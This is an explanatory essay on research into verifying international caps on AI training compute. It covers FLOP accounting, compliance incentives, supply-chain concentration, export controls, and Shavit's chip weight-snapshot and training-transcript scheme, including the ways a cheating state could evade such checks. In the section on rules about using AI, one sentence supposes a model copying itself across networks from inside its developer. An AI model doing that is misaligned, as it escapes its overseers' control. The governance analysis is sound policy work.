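# The verification research of 2023 and 2024 behind proposals to cap AI training compute internationally

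## What did the first calls to cap AI training leave unanswered?

A compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computing power. Several groups have published drafts of international agreements built around such a cap, and anyone drafting one faces an old problem of arms control, which is how one country can know that another is keeping its word. The problem became urgent for AI in the spring of 2023, when people publicly demanded a halt or limit to AI training before there was any agreed way to check compliance. In 2023 and 2024 a small number of researchers worked on it. They studied records that chips could keep of their own activity, inspections of those chips, the tracking of chip sales, and the experience of nuclear inspectors.

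### Training runs, FLOP and caps

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, a computer uses the current weights to predict each next word in a batch of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step with fresh text thousands or millions of times. The whole process, from the first weights to the final ones, is called a training run.

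Engineers measure a training run by its compute, the amount of arithmetic it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each word fragment of training text, about two to predict the fragment and four to correct the weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and trained on some 300 billion word fragments, so the rule gives roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

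Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time also gives the same total. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, uses this method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He credits Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip of the period, with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take about 3,640 chip-days, or ten chips running for a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.16 million chip-days, or 13,000 chips running for three months. Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed all the time, so as not to underestimate what a cheat could do with a given number of chips. Real developers need more chips than these figures suggest.

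Developers train large models on many chips partly for speed and partly because the weights do not fit in one chip's memory. The chips must exchange results at every step, so developers use AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors with very fast links to one another. Consumer graphics cards, the kind found in gaming computers, have slower links. Shavit describes the largest training runs of the time as using hundreds or thousands of AI chips for weeks or months.

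A compute cap limits the total computation used to train a model. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could not lawfully train a model past that amount, whether on 13,000 chips in three months or on 3,200 in a year. The developer could still train smaller models, serve existing ones to customers, and rent the same chips to climate scientists. A cap is stricter than a reporting threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not forbid them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that no publicly known model had yet reached that threshold. Models have since passed it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

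### What a cap has to settle

Enforcing a cap requires knowing who has the chips, knowing what those chips were used for, and deciding what happens to violators. People often treat these as a single problem, and a good answer to one part can hide the lack of an answer to another.

One unanswered question was how inspectors would know who possesses the chips. If a government buys 20,000 chips through front companies and installs them in a building it never reports, it can train what it likes there while inspectors visit its other sites. Inspecting the known data centres more carefully will not reveal this.

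Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still know little about how the chips were being used. A hall of AI chips looks much the same from outside whether the machines are training a new model, answering questions with an old one or simulating the climate. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. To check compliance with a cap, inspectors need to determine something narrower and in some ways harder than a model's purpose. They need to know whether the work of thousands of chips over several months belonged to a single training run, and how much computation that run used.

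Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreed rule, which here means finding out who has the chips and what they did with them. Enforcement is whatever prevents a violation or responds to one once it is found. Even excellent verification does not stop a violation by itself, and it may detect one too late. A training run produces a file of weights, and Shavit concedes that once a forbidden model exists, its owners can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. If inspectors discover the run a month after it ended, the other parties can punish the state responsible, but they cannot count on recovering the model.

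Shavit calls the party that must show it complied the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. He assumes the Prover is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. The roles are fixed when a national regulator inspects a company, but two rival states each play both, so each has to accept the intrusion it demands of the other.

### Why a state may refuse to go first

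A state might agree that a cap is wise and still not observe it. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that where checking is weak, a state has less to fear from cheating, more reason to cheat first in case its rival does, and a better chance of getting away with it. He says this assumes that states will notice the weak checking, and that without good checking their incentives will resemble either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in which the players have little trust.

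What verification can achieve depends heavily on which of the two games the states are playing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state values mutual restraint at 4, training alone while its rival holds back at 3, a race at 2, and holding back alone at 0. This is an assurance game, because each side does best when both keep the deal. If a state thinks its rival will comply with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* and training is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. Good verification may be enough here without any penalty, since each side lacks only evidence about the other.

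If the value of training alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which training gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Proof that the rival is complying only makes cheating more attractive. The state will hold back only if it expects to lose something by cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the response reduces the cheat's payoff by *L*, then restraint towards a compliant rival gives the higher payoff only when 4 is greater than 5 − *pL*, that is, when *pL* exceeds 1. If either *p* or *L* is zero, the agreement fails, so it needs both verification and enforcement.

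In Shavit's example, rivals would all prefer to test their models more carefully but cannot tell whether the others are doing so, which makes it an assurance game. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from the stronger model is in a prisoner's dilemma instead. Nobody in 2023 could show which description fitted the United States or China, and it may have been different for each.

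### The demands of spring 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, brought the idea of stopping large training runs to a wide public. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

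The Future of Life Institute's open letter contains no verification method, as WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* immediately pointed out. The letter mentions "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, but only in a list of institutions for policymakers to build, separately from the pause. Outsiders could not even work out the threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) said that total training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which brought the demand close to a compute cap. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument has some force for a brief pause but none for a standing cap, which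 would give rivals years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME essay published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, including those run by governments and militaries. He wanted states to shut down every large cluster of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), track all GPUs sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

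Yudkowsky was more explicit than anyone else at the time about possession and punishment. In notes he added over the next two days, he defended his frankness by arguing that every effective treaty ultimately rests on force, and he cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. His essay gives no way to tell what a chip has been doing, but his plan hardly needs one. If all large clusters are illegal, proving a violation only requires showing that a cluster exists, and a satellite or a spy may be enough for that. The ban would also end everything else that large clusters do. A government that wants to keep its data centres and forbid only certain training runs has to look inside them.

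In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* gave some detail on what "verifiable" could mean. It recommends that governments monitor the use of compute at data centres in their own jurisdictions, make access to large amounts of it conditional on a risk assessment, and regulate the chip supply chain so that firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, can alert regulators to unauthorised large runs. A footnote credits Shavit, whose paper had come out in the same month as the open letter, with a detailed system. In his design, however, chips would keep traces of their work for inspectors to interpret afterwards rather than send alerts. He presented it as a set of open problems, not a system ready to install. The brief also mentions that companies subject to US export controls had got round them by renting computing power from cloud providers,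 so a register of who owns the chips would not show who is using them.

Its compute measures are meant for a government supervising companies in its own territory. Under an agreement between states, the government itself may break the rules, and a national regulator would not help in that case.

No pause followed the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures by September, and The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had never expected companies to stop. He said their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". This fits Baker's account of mistrust but is weak evidence for it, because the letter was not binding and firms expecting large profits might have carried on even if they had known everything about one another's data centres.

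### Can anyone count AI?

Doubts about controlling AI by treaty predated the letter. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out the sceptics' argument that a general-purpose technology from the civilian economy is far harder to restrict than landmines or missiles. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison stated these doubts most forcefully in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in October 2023.

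They argue that nuclear limits were possible because warheads were hard to make and could be counted, so each power could verify what the other was doing. AI, by contrast, advances in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. As they put it, "Nuclear weapons are tangible; the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual." They add that arms control took decades, which is too slow for AI, and that private companies, not governments, are in the lead. They also write that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor would use to threaten its survival. They compare the calls for a pause to the American plan of 1946 to hand atomic weapons to an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected outright.

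Kissinger and Allison are largely right. A trained model is a file and an algorithm is an idea, so a treaty that tried to count either would fail. But their argument overlooks the training of frontier models, which requires thousands of expensive machines in buildings with a large supply of electricity. They rely on this requirement themselves when they call the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, partly because only those two have the computing capacity to train the most advanced models. They also want a US commission to require continuous assessment of that capacity, and they end by proposing an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

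Inspectors can therefore count chips, but they learn less from this than from counting warheads. A warhead above the treaty limit is itself a violation, whereas a chip is legal to own until someone uses it in a forbidden run, and its exterior doesn't show what it has computed. Better inspection cannot refute the claim about great powers; at most it removes one of the reasons for their behaviour.

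Three works then took up the problem. Shavit, in March 2023, proposed that chips log traces of the models they train, that developers keep matching records of each run, and that governments follow AI chips through the supply chain. Baker, in April 2023, reviewed how states had verified three types of nuclear treaty and concluded that substantial preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties for AI to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Sastry and colleagues, in February 2024, argued that governments can identify, count and track computing hardware in a way they cannot with data, algorithms or trained models.

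## Why limit computing power rather than data, algorithms or people?

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people, and a government that wanted to limit AI could try to control any of the four. In 2018, Tim Hwang was among the first to point out that computing power deserved special attention. Sastry and colleagues made the full case in 2024. They argue that computing power is easier to track than the other inputs and particularly important to the most capable models.

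The compute that developers used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. They kept buying more because it kept improving their models. Researchers have found that, for a given model design, error in predicting text falls along a power law as compute grows, so each further 10% cut in error requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Such regularities, known as scaling laws, don't reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, which can happen suddenly. A limit set in FLOP is therefore only a rough limit on what a model can do.

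Sastry and colleagues do not recommend that governments cap training or adopt any other policy. The nineteen authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, write that they disagree widely about which, if any, of the measures they describe would be desirable, and none had to agree with every claim.

### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs an industrial building. A server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon's cloud business had announced would need more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three months would take about 43,000 chips and 55 megawatts if the chips reached 30% of their rated speed. Buildings of this size need permits and large power connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had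 capacities above 100 megawatts in 2023. But a state could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so an inspector who found one would not know from the building alone whether it contained AI chips.

Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to run a computation must own chips or rent time on someone else's, and whoever holds the chips can refuse, if necessary by disconnecting them. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another. Data and algorithms are harder to control. Anyone who downloads a published paper can copy it for almost nothing, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Excludability is less useful between states, because the state holding the chips may be the one under suspicion, and no foreign government can disconnect its data centres. Other governments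 can only refuse to sell it chips in the first place, which works as long as there are few other sellers.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the bandwidth of the links between them. People are much harder to measure. Citation counts are a crude guide to a scientist's ability, and civil liberties rightly restrict what a government may do to control where researchers work and what they think about. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be easily measured, reported and verified. This is true of hardware, but a compute cap depends on measuring how much compute a developer used in a training run, and they acknowledge that methods for doing this are not yet standard. They add in their list of open research questions that, with existing techniques, monitoring what chips are doing is probably too intrusive between states.

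The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs to training and the finished model on all four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
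| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements made without a scoring method, but their ordering is hard to dispute. The trained model rates high only for concentration, presumably because only tens of organisations work at the frontier, and this concentration does not help an inspector once someone has copied the model file. Compute's high rating for detectability holds only while training needs large clusters in one place.

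### Who makes the chips

In 2024 a handful of companies controlled the main steps in making AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and a newcomer cannot quickly copy them because they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This concentration supports the other three properties, because chips can be counted at a few factories and a few sellers can refuse to supply a buyer.

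On 7 October 2022 the United States prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software China would need to make its own. It updated the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues cite the controls as evidence that governments were already governing AI through compute. They also warn that cutting off a country would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would reduce the ability to govern AI through compute.

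Outside China the concentration has barely changed. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores about 10,000 because ASML is still the only supplier. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor, and that market scores 4,174. One firm supplies about 86% of AI chips. Akimitsu also reports that 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication is in Taiwan, based on research from 2021. New factories cannot quickly reduce this concentration, since a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build,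 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese AI chip market. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls. In the first half of 2026 it had 34%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Four other Chinese firms together held 19% of the market. Nvidia's customers in China still prefer its chips for the hardest work, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

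It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. Huang has an obvious interest in blaming them, and China was working towards chip independence long before October 2022. Better evidence comes from December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order it, and then only for specific institutions and uses. By then Beijing was encouraging firms to buy domestic chips. A country that has learned its supply can be cut off may not go back to depending on it, even when the supplier offers to resume sales.

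China's chipmaking still lags well behind. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that Chinese firms would ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the previous year's total but only about 13% of the world market. It attributed this to low manufacturing yields, an unstable supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the dominance of CUDA, the Nvidia software that most developers use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power.

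China is even further behind in the machines that make the chips. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that China's lithography makers aim to produce five older deep-ultraviolet machines a year, against ASML's 130, and that a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to produce a chip. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source for EUV machines and said the light source was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade.

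A small share of the world market can still be a lot of chips. Suppose a Huawei chip were only a tenth as fast as an H100, a deliberately low guess. A three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 130,000 Huawei chips instead of 13,000 H100s, if their owner could link them efficiently. Huawei shipped more than four times 130,000 chips in six months. Barnett (2026) argues more generally in *The Closing Window* that enough untracked chips can defeat a limit on training even if they are a small fraction of the total. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such limits, so he has no reason to play down how well they would work.

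The concentration of chipmaking therefore still makes chips easier to count, but it is less useful than it was for withholding them. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, and Barnett judges that tracking their new output is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says the same but notes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. In 2022 Washington and a few allies could act on the supply chain without China's consent, but a cap that also covered China's own chips would need it, because inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese plants.

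In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Yoon et al. (2026) say that regulators cannot control how concentrated chipmaking is, and conclude that any scheme relying on that concentration can work only for a limited time. China also has a choke point it can use. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and Akimitsu recounts that it required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

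### Why rules on using AI would not be enough

Regulators could leave AI training alone and restrict what people do with finished models, much as most industries can make their products freely but are held responsible for the harm those products do. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to be part of any system, but they give two reasons why such rules would not prevent the most severe harms.

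Limits on using a model would be hard to enforce because regulators could not find all the users. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a single copy may run on a few dozen. Anyone who obtains the weights, whether the developer published them or a thief took them, can run the model at a site the regulator does not know about. The thief might work for a foreign government that does not fear the regulator's penalties.

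The other reason is that even a small deployment of a model can do great damage. If someone used a model to design a new pathogen, the design could spread far beyond the computer that produced it. A model that could copy itself across networks might do so from inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it. The danger could be greater there, since an internal model may have access to private code and its own weights.

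Barnett adds that a state which trained a dangerous model could not later prove it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. To be certain that no copies remained in use, other states would have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model.

Together these reasons make a good case for acting before a dangerous model exists. But limits on large training runs may not be enough, because a specialised model trained with little compute may also be dangerous. A cap is also hard to draft because it has to distinguish training from running models for customers, which uses the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Running models takes up most AI compute. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90% of its AI workload, and Nvidia estimated 80% to 90%.

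### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute could strengthen three capacities of government. They call them visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI and how. Much of this could come from information that already exists. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute each customer uses, and a customer who has used too little cannot have trained a very large model there. Some patterns of use are also visible from outside the chip. A cluster that serves customers exchanges data with the internet constantly, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. The paper also discusses an international registry of AI chips and ways of recording workloads without exposing their contents. It illustrates the possible benefit with the Cold War "missile gap", when American overestimates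 of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for a bigger American arsenal. According to the paper, better information could calm a race in AI, but in some cases could speed one up.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments already do this when they give academics time on public supercomputers, and they could do more for poorer countries, which host few of the large data centres. They could also use allocation to slow AI as a whole. A quota on the number of AI chips made each year would be simple, but it would raise prices and hurt the buyers who can least afford it. Governments could instead set up a compute reserve, modelled on strategic oil reserves, buying most new AI chips at market prices and releasing them gradually. In one illustration, the reserve's managers decide every six months how much to release. If they thought AI was moving too fast for society to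 adapt, they might fill only half of each order and hold the rest for at least another six months, perhaps allowing its use for harmless work in the meantime. The owners would lose money as the chips aged, and whoever ran the reserve would have unusual power over the industry.

A joint international AI project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory, could also shift compute between rivals. Each country would raise its contribution as the others raised theirs. The more a country contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size at home. These contributions would give states evidence about each other without chip inspections, as would satellite images of data centres, which have also been suggested. But the contributions would be weak evidence about a country rich enough to pay for both the joint project and a secret one.

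To enforce limits, a regulator could fine offenders, cut off their supply of chips, or require cloud companies to refuse large jobs to customers who had not passed an audit. Sastry and colleagues also describe changes to the chips themselves that could block forbidden uses or require several parties to approve a large run, and they call these ideas highly speculative. They use "compute caps" here to mean limits on how many chips can be linked together. This differs from a cap on the compute of a training run, which a small cluster could exceed by running for longer.

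A national regulator can use the three capacities together by detecting a violation, punishing the company and reducing its access to chips. States can detect each other's violations if they consent to monitoring, but no authority above them can punish a violator. Export controls are the only form of compute governance that one great power has used against another at scale, and they involved neither inspection nor agreement. They are a precedent for acting on the supply chain, but they provide little evidence about whether two rivals could verify a limit that both had accepted.

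### The comparison with uranium

Nuclear controls are the obvious model for limiting a physical input, and Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and AI chips in an appendix. Mines produce uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models above or below some level of capability. Both chains are long and expensive and lead to civilian and dangerous products. Governments could track AI chips as they track nuclear material, by keeping records, assigning serial numbers and sending inspectors.

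Inspectors of enrichment plants pay special attention to breakout time, the shortest time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By the same calculation, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s running at full speed would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Compute looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have a single supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control group of governments, monitors goods with both civilian and military uses, and between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of them.

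The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium fails in several places. A chip is like the centrifuge rather than the uranium, because what passes through it is data. Enriched uranium has few uses, but a capable model has many, so it is harder to say which products are forbidden. Nuclear inspectors also rely heavily on radiation to identify and measure material, and customs officers can detect it at a border, but AI chips are not radioactive and give off nothing comparable.

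The most serious difference between compute and nuclear material is that published model weights let a person with moderate skill skip the expensive training. Published information about bomb design has not been enough for most countries to build a bomb, because they still need the material. A uranium stockpile also stays in one place, where inspectors can weigh it or a treaty can require it to be shipped abroad. Because weights can spread once they exist, controls on compute have to work before the training run ends, whereas the nuclear system developed over decades, largely in response to crises. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before powerful weights become widely available.

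### Privacy, leaks and concentrated power

The strongest objections to limiting computing power come from people who fear the regulator more than the technology. Sastry and colleagues repeatedly cite two of them, the American technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai. Critics of compute licensing warned in 2023 that it would create barriers to competition, concentrate power and let large companies capture their regulators. Monitoring computation could also expose people's private lives, since they now do much of their work, reading and talking through computers.

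The paper's best answer to the privacy objection is its set of five guardrails. Two of them are that governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and that they should use techniques that reveal only what a regulator needs, perhaps a single bit indicating whether a company complied. Exempting small-scale and non-AI computing would give up little oversight. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. It also puts the cost of renting enough cloud compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run at no less than $100 million, far beyond the means of individuals. Its own assumptions about chip speed and rental prices give about $520 million for a run of that size, which would put it even further out of reach. The $100 million figure matches a run the size of GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

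Leaks are harder to prevent. A regulator that collected reports on every large training run would know which companies were ahead and how much they had spent, and rival firms and foreign spies would want that information. The regulator's own staff might later join one of those rivals. Recommended safeguards include secure channels, limited access and asking for less information, which reduce the risk without removing it. The problem is worse under a treaty, especially for military data centres, because the inspectors may report to a government from which the inspected state is trying to keep secrets.

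The remaining guardrails limit how governments use their power over compute. Governments should control compute only where the possible harm is so great that nobody could pay for it afterwards. They should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, and the rules should include legal protections such as limits on what regulators may demand, protection for whistle-blowers and a right to challenge decisions in court. Thierer and Howard could accept all of these and still object, because the protections depend on the good behaviour of the state that holds the new powers. Other people could also try to seize a switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely.

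A 2024 paper described control over computation as fairly widely distributed, but that is now harder to maintain for AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This concentration makes inspection easier because there are fewer owners to visit. It also weakens the objection that regulation would concentrate a power now held by many, though it gives critics a new reason to worry about an alliance between a few companies and the state. Courts and legislatures can restrain such an alliance within a democracy, but an inspectorate created by treaty would have no court above it unless the signatory states set one up.

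## How could a chip show which training run it took part in?

Under Shavit's scheme of chip logs and matching records, an inspector could pick a chip months after a run, read the traces it had saved and ask the owner which training run they came from. The owner would have to produce a history of that run for the inspector to test. The scheme would normally detect a forbidden run after it has ended. Inspectors could catch some runs earlier by setting their threshold well below the legal limit and checking chips continuously, but the scheme includes no way to switch a chip off.

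### What the chip records

Each chip in a large training run holds one portion of the model's weights, called a shard, which contains millions or billions of numbers. These numbers change at every step, so the shard in a chip's memory is always a current product of the run. Shavit proposes copying the shard occasionally and calls each copy a weight snapshot.

At random moments, the chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip's work and send a copy of the shard to the ordinary processor in the same server, which would save it on storage that the Prover controls. The firmware would also compute a hash of the shard, which is a short string, typically 32 bytes long regardless of the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with a matching hash. The hash reveals nothing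 useful about the weights, but the Prover could not later hand over a different shard undetected, because its hash would not match.

The firmware can store the hash in chip memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip can send the hash to a server the Verifier trusts and wait for the server to confirm receipt before resuming work.

The firmware has to save snapshots at random times. If it saved one every day at noon, the Prover could load a harmless model's weights at 11:59 and resume the forbidden run at 12:01. In Shavit's design, the firmware has a tiny chance of taking a snapshot at each tick of the chip's clock, so the Prover gets no warning. A central server could coordinate the snapshots and make them rarer, but its signal would have to pass through the Prover's network, and the Prover could swap the weights before letting the signal reach the chip.

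Saving snapshots also slows training. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average, so about 5% of chips would save none in 30 days. The chips in a training run work in step, so when one pauses to save a snapshot, the others may have to wait. A run on 13,000 chips would produce 1,300 snapshots a day, and if each one held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose 1.5% of its time. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

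### Protecting the log from the chip's owner

The Prover has the chip in its own building, so it could try to install firmware that saves no snapshots. Shavit relies on digital signatures to prevent this. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The chip would run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and manufacturers would sign only firmware that saves snapshots. Nvidia used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

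Signatures alone don't guarantee that a chip keeps logs. Manufacturers have already signed older firmware that logs nothing, so chips must also refuse to revert to earlier versions. An owner might delay installing the new firmware until just before an inspection. Remote attestation would expose this, because the chip regularly sends the Verifier a signed statement of which firmware it is running. A manufacturer working secretly with its government could still hide a way to turn off logging in the firmware. Shavit suggests that publishing the designs of the chips' security components would help, but he does not solve the wider problem of sabotaged supply chains.

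A government would have unlimited physical access to its chips, and could also use that access to defeat their security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so Shavit adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips, large enough to include at least one from any big forbidden run. The inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which shows that the owner has not sold it, then reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Inspections can happen in the data centre, but a government that does not want foreign inspectors inside could instead remove the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral site.

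The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between training programs. The Prover could declare the location, and the firmware could save a copy of the running code so inspectors can check the declaration later. More intrusively, a server that the Verifier trusts could approve every program before a chip runs it, much as Apple approves the software on its phones.

### From a snapshot to a training run

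Inspectors can learn almost nothing from a snapshot alone, since it contains one shard out of perhaps thousands and they don't know how many others there were. But a shard is extremely distinctive, because its values depend on the run's settings, starting weights and all the data used so far. Even with every number rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values.

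Shavit therefore requires developers to keep a training transcript for each run. It contains the settings, the data in training order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the Prover must supply the transcript of the run that produced it. Refusing would itself suggest guilt, as in a financial audit.

An authentic transcript contains everything inspectors need to apply a compute cap. They can calculate the run's compute using the rule of six FLOP per weight for each word fragment, then compare it with the limit. They could also enforce rules on the type of data or on the finished model's test scores. But the Prover needs a transcript for every run that a sampled chip took part in, however small, because a shard from a small run looks just like a shard from a large one. The Prover also has to keep the checkpoints,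 each of which may take up terabytes, until the inspectors have finished.

Inspectors can't easily tell whether the transcript is authentic. They could repeat the entire run and check whether they get the same weights, but that would take as much compute as the original. Even an honest Prover would fail this test, because tiny hardware differences make two otherwise identical runs drift apart. A match also wouldn't prove the transcript authentic if the Prover had found a false history that leads to the same shard. In the crudest version, the Prover claims that the shard came from the random starting weights, before any training.

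### Checking a transcript without seeing it

A transcript holds the data, settings and weights that a developer most wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes that the two sides check it on a small cluster of chips they both trust. The cluster is air-gapped (it has no connection to the outside world) and has no permanent storage.

The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript's parts, and perhaps the distances between successive checkpoints. The Verifier chooses which parts to test and gives their hashes to the cluster. The Prover then loads the data for those parts onto the cluster, which confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the Verifier's tests and reports whether the Prover passed. The cluster can also add up the compute or apply any other agreed rule, again without showing the Verifier the inputs.

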